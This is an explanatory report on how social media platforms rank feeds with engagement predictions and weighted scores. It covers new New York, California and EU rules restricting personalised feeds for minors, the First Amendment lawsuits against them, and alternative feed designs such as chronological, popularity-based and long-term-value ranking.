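# Removing engagement-based ranking from children's social media feeds: whether it can be verified and what it would cost

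## How a social media feed is ranked

A social media feed is the scrolling column of posts in an app such as Instagram, TikTok or X (formerly Twitter). Software called a recommender system chooses and orders the posts. Most large platforms use engagement-based ranking, which puts the posts a user is most likely to watch, like, comment on or share at the top. Several governments and courts now restrict this kind of ranking for minors, and New York's rules take effect on 25 January 2027. These restrictions largely concern which data about a child platforms may use to choose and order posts, and platforms use such data at several points before a post appears on screen.

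All social media platforms build a feed through much the same sequence of steps. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a guide from an expert group convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, divides the process into four: the platform removes posts that break its rules, picks out candidates, scores each one, and adjusts the resulting order. It adds advertisements last.

### Gathering candidates

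A large platform can hold billions of items, too many to evaluate closely each time someone opens the app, so a fast, fairly crude model first makes a shortlist. Instagram's main feed starts with posts from accounts the user follows. As of June 2026, the first model keeps about 700 posts and the system then scores about 500, according to *Instagram Feed AI system*, one of Meta's public descriptions of its software. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's explanation of X's public code, reports that X gathers a few thousand candidates, selects 50 and displays 35.

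Shortlisting already depends on who the user is, so a platform that stopped scoring posts but kept its shortlist would still have a personalised feed.

### Predicting what the user will do

Machine-learning models then estimate how likely the user is to take each of many possible actions on each shortlisted post. Facebook has more than 100 such models, according to Meta, and X makes about sixty predictions per post. In its 2024 public introduction to its system, TikTok lists actions including liking, sharing, commenting, following the author, finishing the video, skipping it and marking it "Not Interested". Some of Instagram's predictions are narrower, such as the chance that the user will spend more than ten seconds on the first post, or that this post will keep the user in the feed for the rest of the session.

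The models use signals, meaning any data that help with the estimate. Facebook uses thousands of them, including how long the user looks at photos, how often the user interacts with each friend, the time of day and the phone's battery level. The models also use other people's behaviour. If a stranger has engaged with two of the same TikTok videos as a user, the system may predict that a third video the stranger engaged with will appeal to that user.

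### Combining the predictions into a score

The predictions often conflict. Facebook (2021) illustrated the problem with a user called Juan, who is likelier to like a friend's running video than an article about the Milky Way, but likelier to comment on the article. The platform has to decide how much a comment is worth against a like. In the traditional design it gives each action a fixed weight and adds up the results:

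**score(user, post) = Σₐ wₐ × P(a | user, post)**

Here *a* runs over the possible actions, P(a | user, post) is the predicted probability that the user will take action *a* on seeing the post, and wₐ is the weight the platform has given that action. Unwelcome actions, such as reporting a post, have negative weights. The formula treats quantities like viewing time the same way, but uses the predicted number of seconds instead of a probability.

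Take an invented case. A platform has two videos to place for one fifteen-year-old: a piano lesson and a clip of a disputed goal.

| | Watches to the end | Likes | Comments | Taps "not interested" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | 1 | 10 | −20 | |
| Piano lesson | 60% | 10% | 1% | 0.2% | 0.76 |
| Disputed goal | 40% | 6% | 8% | 1% | 1.06 |

The piano lesson scores 0.60 + 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.76, and the clip of the disputed goal scores 0.40 + 0.06 + 0.80 − 0.20 = 1.06. The clip ranks first, although the teenager is less likely to finish or like it than the piano lesson and five times as likely to dismiss it, because comments add 0.80 to its score. If an engineer cuts the weight on comments from 10 to 4, the piano lesson leads by 0.70 to 0.58, even though the videos and the teenager's habits are the same. The order flips at a weight of about 5.7.

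Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote in an August 2026 post that the reply prediction had been the largest source of "ragebait" in users' feeds, because angry replies lifted the posts that provoked them (quoted in Engadget, *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*). In response, X raised the weight of a predicted reply from 5 to 20 where the viewer and the author follow each other, so that conversations between friends would count for more than quarrels with strangers.

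Those numbers are public because X added its working weights to its open code on 13 August 2026, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. Meta and TikTok list their predictions but not the weights. In X's release, a like had a weight of 0.5, copying a post's link 20 and a report −234. Each weight multiplies the predicted chance that this viewer will take that action, not the number of likes or reports the post already has. Many people missed this and divided 234 by 0.5 to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are so rare that they need a large weight to affect the ranking. A 0.01% chance of a report lowers a post's score by about 0.023 points, roughly what a 5% chance of a like adds.

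The weights also change. Mick reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that by December a like on X was worth 0.708, and the penalty for a predicted "not interested" had gone from −43.2 to −55.72 in four steps. The results of a single inspection of such a system therefore stay accurate for a few weeks at best.

On some platforms, engineers assign a value to each kind of past behaviour, and a neural network learns from these labels to predict the value of showing a given post to a given user. These platforms have no visible list of weights, so an outsider would have to look in the training data to find out which behaviours the platform has chosen to value.

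Commercial aims guide how platforms rank feeds. Cotter (2025) explains in *Trump's deal will fundamentally change the TikTok For You algorithm going forward* that TikTok's system treats likes, comments and viewing time as proxies for whether users will come back and how long they will stay. Platforms funded by advertising earn more when users return and stay longer.

### Demotions, variety and advertisements

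The order of a feed depends on safety systems as well as the score. Platforms lower or remove posts that these systems flag, but they do so at different points. Facebook predicts whether a post is problematic and includes that prediction in the relevance score. TikTok keeps some videos out of the pool, including any from accounts held by under-16s. X runs a separate visibility check after scoring, which is why it selects 50 posts to fill 35 places. That check is stricter for strangers' posts than for those from followed accounts, so the same post can be removed from one user's feed and stay in another's.

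Platforms then apply rules to keep the feed varied. TikTok replaces a video that is too similar to the ones next to it, for example because they use the same sound. On X, an author's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third keeps 43.75%, and later posts keep less, down to a floor of 25%. X also multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the user does not follow the account that posted it.

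Facebook then mixes in recommended posts from outside the user's connections and finally adds advertisements. X may reorder ordinary posts at this stage so that advertisements appear next to suitable posts. An investigator who records what appears on the screen therefore sees the combined result of several processes and cannot work out the posts' scores from their order.

### Followed accounts and strangers' videos

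Apps differ most in where the candidates come from. Facebook's main feed and the older form of Instagram's feed draw mainly on posts from friends, followed accounts, Pages and groups, which Meta calls "connected" content. TikTok's For You feed, Instagram's Reels and YouTube's Shorts draw mainly on videos from accounts the user doesn't follow. On TikTok, a follow is one signal among many. Meta's *Instagram Reels Chaining AI system* describes a pool that mixes reels from followed accounts with reels similar to those the user recently engaged with. A first model cuts this pool to about 100.

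Some feeds now mix posts from followed accounts with recommended ones. Instagram's main feed includes suggested posts, which a second recommender system picks from public content across the platform. X scores posts from followed accounts and strangers together in one pool.

Removing ranking changes a feed of followed accounts far less than a feed of recommended posts, because the user has already chosen whose posts can appear. Suppose a girl follows 150 accounts that together publish 80 posts a day. Without ranking, she still gets those 80 posts, newest first, but she loses the suggested posts and may have to scroll further to find her best friend's photograph.

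A feed of strangers' videos has no such pool. The platform uses behavioural data both to choose a few candidates from an enormous stock of videos and to sort them. Showing the newest first would fill the feed with whatever people anywhere in the world had just uploaded. Without behavioural data, the platform has to select videos some other way, such as by followed accounts, overall popularity, or a topic or search term that the user supplies.

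Neither of Meta's non-personalised options for reels keeps the endless stream of unfamiliar videos that people open these products to watch. On Reels, the "Following" setting shows only reels from followed accounts, newest first. A teenager who follows six accounts on a video app would reach the end of such a feed in minutes. On Facebook, a user who wants reels that are not personalised has to search for them, according to Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*. Moehring and colleagues point out that a platform with no follow function could not comply with a rule that allowed only posts from followed accounts.

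### What users do and what they ask for

Platforms use two broad kinds of data to rank a feed. A behavioural signal is a record of something the user did, such as watching a video twice, pausing over a photograph or skipping a post within two seconds. A stated preference is something the user asked for, such as to follow an account, see a topic or block a word. The platform must guess at the reasons for behaviour, because people also pause over posts that disgust them and comment on posts they hate.

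Such guesses can be systematically wrong. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) summarises a study that surveyed 715 X users about their personal values and compared the answers with each user's feed of followed accounts and algorithmic For You feed. The algorithm was more likely to promote posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that matched them. The study covered X users in general, and X is full of political argument, so the size of the mismatch may not carry over to teenagers watching dance videos. But the mechanism, in which a platform treats a strong reaction as a sign that the user wants to see more, does not depend on politics.

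Platforms collect stated preferences. Facebook's "Show more" and "Show less" buttons temporarily raise or lower the score of similar posts, and Facebook surveys users on whether a post was "worth your time". Tapping "Not interested" on a suggested Instagram post blocks further suggestions from its author, according to Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*.

In practice the two kinds overlap. Meta classes likes, comments and reshares as "explicit" signals and viewing as "implicit", but the company still has to infer what a like means. Few users answer surveys, so the platform uses the answers it gets to train a model that predicts everyone else's. On Reels, one prediction is how likely the user is to click "Interested" if asked, and its inputs include the videos the user has saved and the authors whose reels the user abandoned within three seconds. The result looks like a stated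 preference but is a forecast built from behaviour. A rule that allows feeds based on what a child requested needs to specify whether such a forecast counts as a request.

When an account is new, the ranking system has no past behaviour to use. TikTok asks new users to choose interests, such as pets or travel, and shows those who decline a general selection of popular videos, according to motoring.co.za's *How TikTok recommends videos for #ForYou feed*, a report on the company's own explanation. The device's language, region and operating system also help at the start. The user's first likes, comments and replays then begin to personalise the feed. X's code includes a different approach, off by default, that would multiply the scores of strangers' posts by 0.00001 for brand-new viewers, leaving them with almost nothing except posts from accounts they follow.

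## What the new rules forbid

New York, California and the European Union all restrict personalised feeds. They differ over which users the restriction covers and who can lift it.

| Law | Who it covers | Rule on feeds | Who can lift it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York: SAFE for Kids Act | Under-18s | No "addictive feed" | A parent | Takes effect 25 January 2027; a trade group has sued |
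| California: SB 976 | Under-18s | No "addictive feed" | A parent | Two courts have refused to block the feed rule; on appeal |
| California: AB 1709 | Under-16s | No "addictive feed" and no autoplay | Nobody | Takes effect 1 January 2027; Meta, Google and TikTok have sued |
| EU: Digital Services Act, Article 38 | All users of the largest platforms | At least one option without profiling | The user, who picks an option | In force |
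| EU: Digital Services Act, Article 28 | Under-18s | "Appropriate and proportionate" protection, with no specific ban on ranking | Not applicable | In force |

### Ages, dates and penalties

New York enacted the Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act in 2024, and Attorney General Letitia James released the final rules on 28 July 2026. The Act bars a platform from giving anyone in the state an addictive feed unless it has used reasonable methods to establish that the user is an adult, or has verifiable parental consent, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1501*. Adults therefore have to pass an age check to keep a personalised feed. Platforms also need consent to send minors notifications about these feeds between midnight and 6 a.m. Crowell & Moring's *New York Becomes First State to Restrict Addictive Social Media Features* (2026), a law firm's briefing,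 puts the maximum penalty at $5,000 per violation and adds that platforms may not shut out a minor who declines to seek consent.

California's SB 976, also from 2024, has the same basic design. Until the end of 2026 it applies where the platform actually knows that a user is a minor, and from 2027 platforms must assess users' ages. The law also turns off personalisation by default for minors and sets a default limit of one hour a day.

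AB 1709 goes further. The April 2026 version would have barred under-16s from holding accounts (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 1709*, 2026). Legislators later replaced the account ban with a ban on features (CalMatters, *AB 1709*, 2026), and Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 10 September. From January, a Californian parent can therefore consent to a personalised feed for a sixteen-year-old but not for a younger child. A platform must delete an under-16's account unless the child can keep it without the banned features, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Meta's legal complaint, *Meta Sues California Attorney General Bonta Over AB 1709 Ban* (2026). *Meta sues California to block under-16 feed and autoplay ban* (Rijo, 2026) reports fines of up to $50,000 per affected minor.

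Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling. The law does not make that version the default, even for children, and as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *California has banned personalised feeds for under-16s*, an opt-out depends on people finding it. Article 28 requires platforms open to minors to give these users a high level of privacy, safety and security. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of July 2025 on that article advise platforms to prioritise children's explicit choices over behavioural signals.

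### The definitions compared

The New York State Senate's *Section 1500* starts with a broad definition of an addictive feed. A feed is addictive if a platform recommends, selects or prioritises several pieces of media that users made or shared, and data tied to the user or their device plays any part in the choice. A feed that is almost entirely chronological still qualifies if one behavioural signal moves a few posts up. The definition does not mention compulsive use or time spent.

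The statute then excludes feeds that rely only on one or more of the following:

- information that is not persistently associated with the user or device and does not concern the user's previous interactions with other people's posts;
- privacy or accessibility settings that the user selected, or technical information about the device;
- an express request for specific media, for an author the user subscribes to, or for posts in a page or group the user subscribes to;
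- an express request to block such media or to move it up or down;
- private messages between users;
- a specific search;
- the next item in an existing sequence from the same author or source;
- steps that the act itself makes necessary.

According to Inside Privacy, a law-firm blog, the main test in the attorney general's rules treats a feed as addictive if the platform chooses posts using either information persistently associated with the user or device, or the user's previous interactions with user-generated content, including interactions on other platforms.

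SB 976 uses much of the same language as New York's law, with a few important differences. Its definition expressly covers information "provided by the user," such as what a child types into a profile, as well as information otherwise associated with the user. It exempts search terms only if the platform does not persistently associate them with the user. Requested videos lose their exemption if they play automatically. SB 976 also lets platforms use signals about whether someone is a minor, which New York's list of exemptions does not include.

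The European test concerns profiling, which EU data-protection law defines as the automated use of personal data to evaluate a person's characteristics, such as interests or behaviour. Article 38 covers recommendations of any kind of content, whereas the American laws cover only media that users made or shared. A service that recommends only films it has licensed would fall outside New York's definition, whatever data it used.

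### Personalisation and engagement

All three American laws restrict which information about a child may influence the feed, but they leave platforms largely free to choose the feed's goal. A platform can still try to keep children watching, as long as it does not use data about each child to do so.

The scoring formula from the previous section shows how. A platform could drop the user from it and predict how the average viewer will respond:

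**score(post) = Σₐ wₐ × P(a | post)**

The weights and the platform's aim would stay the same if the percentages in the invented example described all viewers instead of one fifteen-year-old. The clip of the disputed goal would still beat the piano lesson by 1.06 to 0.76, because the platform would still value a comment at ten times a like. New York's definition would not cover that feed.

The statute allows a feed of posts from accounts the child follows, as long as no other information about the child affects the feed. The posts do not have to be in chronological order. A platform could sort posts from a child's friends by their total number of comments, but not by how often the child looks at each friend's photographs.

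The act applies to personalised feeds whether or not they aim to maximise engagement. A platform that personalised a child's feed purely to show more educational videos would still need a parent's consent. Summaries of the law sometimes blur this, as when Crowell & Moring describe the act as applying to personalised feeds that aim "to maximize user engagement", a condition the statute does not contain.

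AB 1709 comes closer to regulating the purpose. The text on CalMatters' page defines addictive features as "psychologically exploitative features intended to maximize engagement" that foreseeably lead to compulsive use, and lists addictive feeds and autoplay. Those words could be a condition the state must prove for each feed, or they could just describe the listed features. If they are a condition, a platform could defend a personalised feed by showing that it built the feed for another purpose. Even then, the ban would cover only the listed features and any the attorney general adds, so a most-watched feed that the child scrolls by hand would remain lawful.

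European regulators have dealt with engagement more directly. In February 2026 the European Commission issued preliminary findings that TikTok's design breached the Digital Services Act, naming infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender system. It faulted TikTok for not properly assessing how these features could harm users, including minors, and for not doing enough to reduce the risk. The Commission suggested that TikTok disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks and adapt the recommender. The findings are not binding and TikTok can respond to them, but a final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. This approach can cover a feed that keeps children up at night even if the feed is not personalised. It also leaves platforms much less certain about what is lawful, because the law requires them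 to reduce a risk and does not list forbidden data.

### New York's 20% threshold

New York's act applies only to platforms that offer addictive feeds as a "significant part" of their service. The rules define this as at least 20% of the time monthly active users spend on the platform, over any six-month period. The law firm ZwillGen reads the test the same way, while Crowell & Moring describes it as a share of user interactions.

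Because the measure averages over users, it can miss a service that holds children's attention much more than adults'. An app might have 900,000 adult users and 100,000 teenage users, all spending thirty minutes a day on it. The adults use it mostly for messages and spend three minutes on recommended videos, while the teenagers spend fifteen. Recommended videos then take up 4.2 million of the 30 million daily minutes, or 14%. The app falls outside the act, although its teenage users spend half their time on recommended videos.

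NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, argues in *New York's Final SAFE for Kids Rules Cement an Unconstitutional Censorship Regime* that no platform can measure in advance the share of time users spend on addictive feeds, which leaves the attorney general to decide afterwards who broke the law. This objection is weak for TikTok, whose main screen is a personalised feed. It is stronger for a messaging or gaming app that has added a video tab. Such an app can log the minutes, but it must first decide which of its screens count as addictive feeds, which is not always clear.

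### Hard cases

These cases depend on the statute's wording, and the attorney general or a court could read some of it differently.

A feed of the most-watched videos, the same for everyone, is lawful in New York and California because it uses no information about the user, and it would serve as the non-profiling option under Article 38. Refining that feed can create legal problems. A chart of what fifteen-year-olds are watching is a problem because it depends on the user's age. A chart for Buffalo is probably lawful if the platform works out the city from the current connection and then discards it, but not if it reads the city from a stored profile. Hiding videos that the child has already seen is also a problem, because the platform would need a record of what the child watched, and the selection would then rest "in part" on previous interactions. Read literally, the law could mean that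 a child who opens the app twice in an afternoon sees the same videos at the top both times.

Under New York's law, a feed that bases recommendations on what a child has watched in the current session is an addictive feed, even if the platform deletes the record afterwards. Suppose a girl opens an app and watches three baking videos, and the platform shows her more baking until she closes the app. New York's exclusion requires that the information used is not persistent and does not concern her previous interactions with other people's posts. The feed meets the first condition but fails the second, because watching the videos was an interaction. A platform's lawyers could argue that "previous" means before this session, but the statute contains no such limit. California's exclusion has the same two conditions, so a platform there could use passing facts such as the time of day, but not what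 the child has just watched.

**Topics the user picked.** A child may tick "football" and "drawing" when signing up, but New York's exclusion for requests covers only specific media, authors, pages and groups, not topics. Results are exempt if the child types "football" into a search box, but if the platform stores "football" and uses it to fill the main feed, the choice becomes information persistently associated with the user. A platform could perhaps get round this by turning each topic into a page or group that children subscribe to. The rules, as Inside Privacy summarises them, exempt express requests for "certain media", which may leave a little more room. California's wording is stricter, because a topic is plainly information "provided by the user". The European Commission's guidelines, by contrast, encourage platforms to rely on such choices.

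A child who taps "More like this video" has asked for something, but not for a specific video or author, so the platform has to decide what counts as similar. Showing more videos by the same creator would be safe if they played in sequence. A platform could also reasonably defend opening a separate page of similar videos, because this resembles a search with a video in place of a search term. If the tap also changes the main feed later, the search exclusion no longer helps.

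The rules let a platform demote a self-harm video for everyone, because doing so uses only information about the video. Demoting it for minors uses the viewer's age. California exempts signals about whether a user is a minor. New York exempts only what the SAFE for Kids Act makes necessary, though a court would be unlikely to punish a platform for protecting children as a group. The platform could also avoid the problem by applying the demotion to the whole non-personalised feed. A demotion tailored to one child is the hardest case. If a girl has watched dozens of extreme-diet videos and the platform responds by showing her fewer, it is choosing posts based on her previous interactions. Without a parent's consent, the definition forbids that just as it forbids showing her more. The need would arise less often in a non-personalised feed, since the platform would not have been selecting diet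 videos for her.

**A feed that shows a new account what similar users watch is still an addictive feed.** The platform has no history for the child, so it predicts from others of the same age, sex and region, and those details are persistently associated with the user. But the act makes an exception for technical information about the device, which leaves a gap. A phone's model and operating system may be clues to its owner's income and age, and a platform could argue that the act lets it use them to choose videos.

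### The free-speech dispute

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts the government's power to limit speech. The platforms' case against these laws depends on four claims: that arranging other people's posts is speech, that a personalised feed is such an arrangement, that the laws burden this speech in a way that requires a strong justification, and that protecting children is not a strong enough one. Digital-rights groups add that young people have their own right to receive what the feed would show them.

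The claim that arranging posts is speech comes from *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about Florida and Texas laws that limited how platforms could moderate content. The majority wrote that a platform makes expressive choices when it arranges posts under its own content standards, much as a newspaper editor does. But it did not decide whether this also applies to feeds whose algorithms respond only to what users do online, without regard to those standards. Much of the later litigation is about whether children's feeds are of this kind.

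NetChoice challenged SB 976 in November 2024, arguing in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2024) that the law impaired minors' and adults' access to protected speech. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, refused on 9 September 2025 to block the feed rule. EPIC, a privacy group that filed a brief supporting the state, reports in *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice’s Attack on California’s Addictive Feed Regulation* (2025) that the judges held that *Moody* had not made all algorithmic feeds expressive, and that NetChoice had not shown how each member company's feed worked or what it expressed. The ruling left open whether any particular feed is speech.

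Google and Meta responded by suing separately on 13 November 2025, PPC Land reported, and TikTok brought its own case, so each company could present evidence about its own product. On 5 August 2026 Judge Edward Davila nonetheless refused to block the feed provisions, finding that the companies were unlikely to win on the First Amendment. *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports his reasoning. Davila accepted that moderation can be expressive, because a decision to bar self-harm content reflects a value judgment. He distinguished this from personalisation, in which a platform shows someone cat videos because a model predicts that the person will watch them, not because its executives think cats are good. He described the feed as "merely a mirror" of users' own perceived interests.

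Davila's distinction is easier to draw between two tasks than between two parts of a working feed. Predicting whether a teenager will comment on a video expresses nothing. But people decide how much a comment should count, and platforms sometimes do so for reasons that look editorial, as when X gives extra weight to replies between people who follow each other. Facebook also combines moderation and prediction in a single score. The companies can fairly argue that their feeds reflect human choices as well as users' behavior.

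The state has a good answer, because the laws leave those choices alone. Under SB 976 a platform can still remove posts, favour conversation over argument, or promote science videos, as long as it does so without using data about the individual child. It can no longer tailor the result to each child. The companies would have to show that this tailoring is itself expressive, which is the weakest part of their claim.

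If a feed is speech, the next question is how strictly courts must review the law. Courts apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive, to laws that regulate speech because of its content. They apply a milder test, intermediate scrutiny, to content-neutral laws. The Ninth Circuit rejected NetChoice's argument that exemptions for shopping and review sites made all of SB 976 content-based. However, it considered a provision on hiding like counts content-based and blocked it because the state could have encouraged platforms to offer voluntary filters.

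NetChoice says it has "won injunctions against similar laws in California and Arkansas", but the only block it obtained on California's feed rule was a temporary one while the appeal was pending.

California says it is concerned with how feeds work, not with what they show. In its October 2026 brief to the Ninth Circuit, which is hearing the companies' appeal from Davila's ruling, the state called personalised feeds "habit-forming, addictive" and a cause of many harms to children, according to MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026). Its evidence does not always fit that position. Stanciuc reports that at a hearing in June, the state described a girl who passed out after seeing a "blackout challenge" video in her feed. The danger came from the video, which a feed of the most-watched videos could also have shown her, so the example helps the companies argue that the law is really about content.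 Evidence of compulsive use fits the state's theory better. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Early Win Defending Law Protecting Children* (2025) links each extra hour online to more severe symptoms of depression, but that is a correlation with time spent and does not isolate the effect of ranking.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, puts young people's rights first. With the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Wikimedia Foundation, it filed a brief in the appeal arguing that SB 976 keeps teenagers from tools that bring them other people's speech, as Mackey (2026) explains in *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights*. This argument does not depend on whether the platform is expressing anything, because it claims that the videos in the feed are other people's speech and that teenagers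 have a right to see them.

The California Attorney General's Office replies that the law "does not restrict content in any way", since young users can still search, follow or block accounts, and see a chronological feed. Every lawful video remains available, but children will not search for a subject they have never heard of. The strength of EFF's point therefore depends on how well popularity charts, followed accounts and topic pages would introduce children to unfamiliar subjects.

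AB 1709 gives parents no say, so a parent who wants a personalised feed for a fifteen-year-old cannot have one. When SB 976 survived in 2025, Attorney General Rob Bonta said that it was "time to put families in control", which he cannot say of AB 1709. If Davila is right that a personalised feed is not the platform's speech, the lack of parental choice makes little difference to the companies' own claim. If he is wrong, the state will find a flat ban harder to defend than a consent rule, since it has already enacted the less restrictive alternative.

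Meta sued over AB 1709 on 4 November 2026, asking a federal court to block the law for Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Google and TikTok also sued, according to Patton (2026), *Meta, Google and TikTok Sue to Block California Law Protecting Minors*. Law360's *Meta, TikTok, Google Say Calif. Teen Feed Ban Is Censorship* reports that all three rely on the First Amendment and on Section 230, a 1996 federal law that shields websites from liability for what others post. In *Big Tech Companies Repeat Same Losing Arguments in New Challenge*, EPIC says that the suits mostly repeat arguments Davila rejected in August. That is a fair description of the argument over whether a feed is speech, but SB 976's consent option gave the state a defence that it lacks for AB 1709.

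The flat ban also has critics outside the industry. In *Banning Personalized Social Media Content Feeds for Minors Is Unproductive and Misguided*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, Calvert (2026) calls the law deeply flawed and urges the courts to block it. EFF argued in July that the amended bill was still a ban on social media for under-16s, because a platform may keep a child's account only if it removes the features. That overstates the effect on Instagram, where a child could still see friends' posts, but it is closer to the truth for a video app where children follow few accounts and there is no good substitute feed.

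NetChoice sued Attorney General James over New York's law on 23 November in the Southern District of New York, arguing that the state is interfering with how platforms arrange speech and burdening the privacy of adults who want to keep personalised feeds, according to *NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules* (2026). The state replies that the law addresses how certain feeds and notifications keep children on platforms. Its rules require at least one age-checking method that does not involve a government ID. The New York Attorney General's Office had already filed a *Brief for the States of New York et al. as Amici Curiae* in the companies' California cases. New York belongs to a different federal circuit, so its judge may find Davila's distinction persuasive but is free to reject it.

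## What could replace a ranked feed

A platform barred from personalising a child's feed can show posts from followed accounts in chronological order, show everyone the same popular posts, or build the feed from what the child asks for. Some researchers would keep personalisation but change what the ranking optimises for. Two American court orders of August 2026 instead mainly limited how long teenagers can spend on the apps.

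### Newest posts from followed accounts

To build a chronological feed, a platform needs only the list of accounts the child follows and the time of each post. The child keeps every followed account and can tell why each post appears, but loses suggested posts and any help finding the posts that matter most.

Sorting by time favours accounts that post often. Suppose a boy follows 40 friends who each post once a day and five football accounts that each post 20 times. His friends supply 29% of his 140 daily posts. If the football accounts double their output, his friends' share falls to 17%. Moehring and colleagues warn that chronological feeds encourage "spammy" posting for this reason. They also cite research suggesting that these feeds can raise the share of abusive, political and untrustworthy posts. Much of that research concerned Twitter and an election campaign, so the effect could be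 quite different for a fourteen-year-old who mostly follows classmates.

A platform can reduce the problem without using data about the child, for instance by combining one account's daily posts into a single entry. New York's test would probably allow this. The settlement that Meta reached with state attorneys general in August 2026 leaves less room for such changes. According to PPC Land (2026), it defines a non-personalised feed as posts from friends and followed accounts in chronological order, and lets Meta intervene where reasonably necessary for integrity, security or legal compliance.

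### The same posts for everyone

A popularity feed ranks posts by how the whole audience responds and gives every user the same list. Unlike a chronological feed, it works for a child who follows nobody and offers an endless supply of unfamiliar videos.

A single popularity chart serves minority tastes badly. A chess lesson that delights one viewer in fifty will rank below a prank that a third of viewers watch to the end. Adults also outnumber children on most large platforms, so the chart mostly reflects what adults watch. New videos have no record of popularity, so the platform has to show each one to a sample of users first or estimate its appeal from its content.

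A chart that rewards comments would still favour a video of a disputed goal over a piano lesson. A single chart also spreads mistakes widely, since a dangerous stunt that reaches the top is shown to every child. But the chart is short enough for staff to check by hand, which nobody could do for millions of individual feeds.

Platforms can score each post for quality instead of popularity, using measures that do not depend on the viewer, such as how informative the post is or how likely it is to be spam. Human editors can also choose the posts. Moehring and colleagues cite a study of news recommendations in which software with too little personal data did worse than human editors, which suggests that a platform without children's data should consider employing editors.

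### Feeds built from what children ask for

In a feed based on stated preferences, the child follows accounts, picks topics and mutes words, and the platform selects posts that match. This keeps much of the relevance of a personalised feed and gives the child control over it. The platform still has to rank the matching posts by date, popularity or quality, because a topic like "football" matches millions of videos.

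Moehring and colleagues compare signals by whether the user acted on impulse or after thought, how much effort the action took, whether the platform inferred the preference or the user stated it, and how clear the signal's meaning is. Muted words and survey answers do well on most of these measures, while clicks and long pauses do badly. The researchers therefore regard settings that users choose themselves as the best evidence of what people want in the long run.

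Only a fraction of users use such settings, and the group reports that the settings often have little or no visible effect on the feed even for people who do. A rule could fix that by requiring platforms to honour the settings, as the group recommends. Getting more people to use them is harder. The group suggests offering the choices at sign-up, at particular points in a person's use of the app, and after major changes to the algorithm.

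A request is also not always good for the person who makes it. The group gives the example of a user who could use a setting to see fewer unhealthy diet videos. A girl with an eating disorder might use the same setting to ask for more. A platform would therefore still need content rules that apply whatever the child requests. In New York and California, a feed based on stored topic choices also faces the legal doubts described in the previous section.

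### Ranking for long-term value

The expert group prefers a feed that is still personalised but designed for what it calls "long-term user value", meaning outcomes that match a person's considered, forward-looking preferences. It explains the difference with an analogy from another study, in which a party guest who has been trying to eat better empties a bowl of crisps and the host takes this as a request for more. Engagement-based ranking has the same problem when every impulsive tap is counted as a sign of what the user wants.

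A platform could avoid the mistake by adding predicted survey answers to its scoring formula. In the invented example from earlier, the piano lesson scored 0.76 and the disputed goal 1.06. Suppose the platform also predicts the chance that the teenager would say a video was worth the time, and estimates 30% for the lesson and 8% for the goal. If that prediction has a weight of 5, the lesson scores 0.76 + 1.50 = 2.26 and the goal 1.06 + 0.40 = 1.46. Any weight above about 1.4 puts the lesson first.

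Platforms could also rank by quality, for example by using software that detects insults and slurs. Another approach, called bridging, favours posts that win approval from people who usually disagree. Several platforms already use bridging to choose which "Community Notes", written by users to add context to posts, are shown, but it has had few other large-scale uses. Bridging was designed for political conflict and is less useful for a teenager who watches dance videos. Quality ranking applies more widely, but someone has to define quality, and people disagree about what it means.

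The evidence for these designs is encouraging, but little of it concerns children. In studies the group cites, combining survey answers with engagement data raised users' reported satisfaction. Other researchers used browser extensions to reorder posts on real platforms, and found that people noticed the changes and could make good use of tools that gave them more control. Ranking for other values caused only a low to moderate loss of engagement. However, the group acknowledges that research on engagement-based ranking relies heavily on Twitter, whose posts are easy to analyse, so the results may not apply to short-video apps.

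On this basis the group argues that policymakers who make people choose between today's feeds and chronological ones present "a false choice". In its view, the harm comes mainly from maximising short-term engagement, and platforms can personalise without doing that, by using language, place or what users say in surveys. The group also cites research that personalisation raises satisfaction and makes good content easier to find. It therefore argues that a ban on personalisation "aims at the wrong target" and gives up a useful tool. It also worries that if the law requires only a chronological alternative, and users try it, dislike it and switch back, companies can claim that people prefer engagement-based ranking.

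*Better Feeds* is convincing about what platforms could build, but less so about what a regulator could enforce. A court can define a chronological feed in a sentence, whereas *Better Feeds* lets each platform develop its own way of measuring long-term value. One measure it mentions is how often people return, but TikTok already ranks for return visits, and a compulsive user returns every day. Its safeguards would require platforms to have evidence of what users say they want, keep some users on an unchanged version of the product for at least 12 months, publish the comparison and let an outside auditor check it. Enforcing these requirements would demand far more of a regulator than enforcing a ban on using certain data.

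For minors, the group recommends a feed optimised for long-term value as the default. A platform that has not done enough research to know what serves minors would have to fall back on a non-personalised feed, so the result could initially look much like New York's. To restore personalisation, a platform in New York needs a parent's consent, while under the group's proposal it would need evidence of what serves minors.

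### Limits that leave the ranking alone

Time limits, night blocks and pauses reduce how long a child sees a ranked feed without changing what is in it. If autoplay is turned off, the platform still picks the next video, but the child has to choose to start it.

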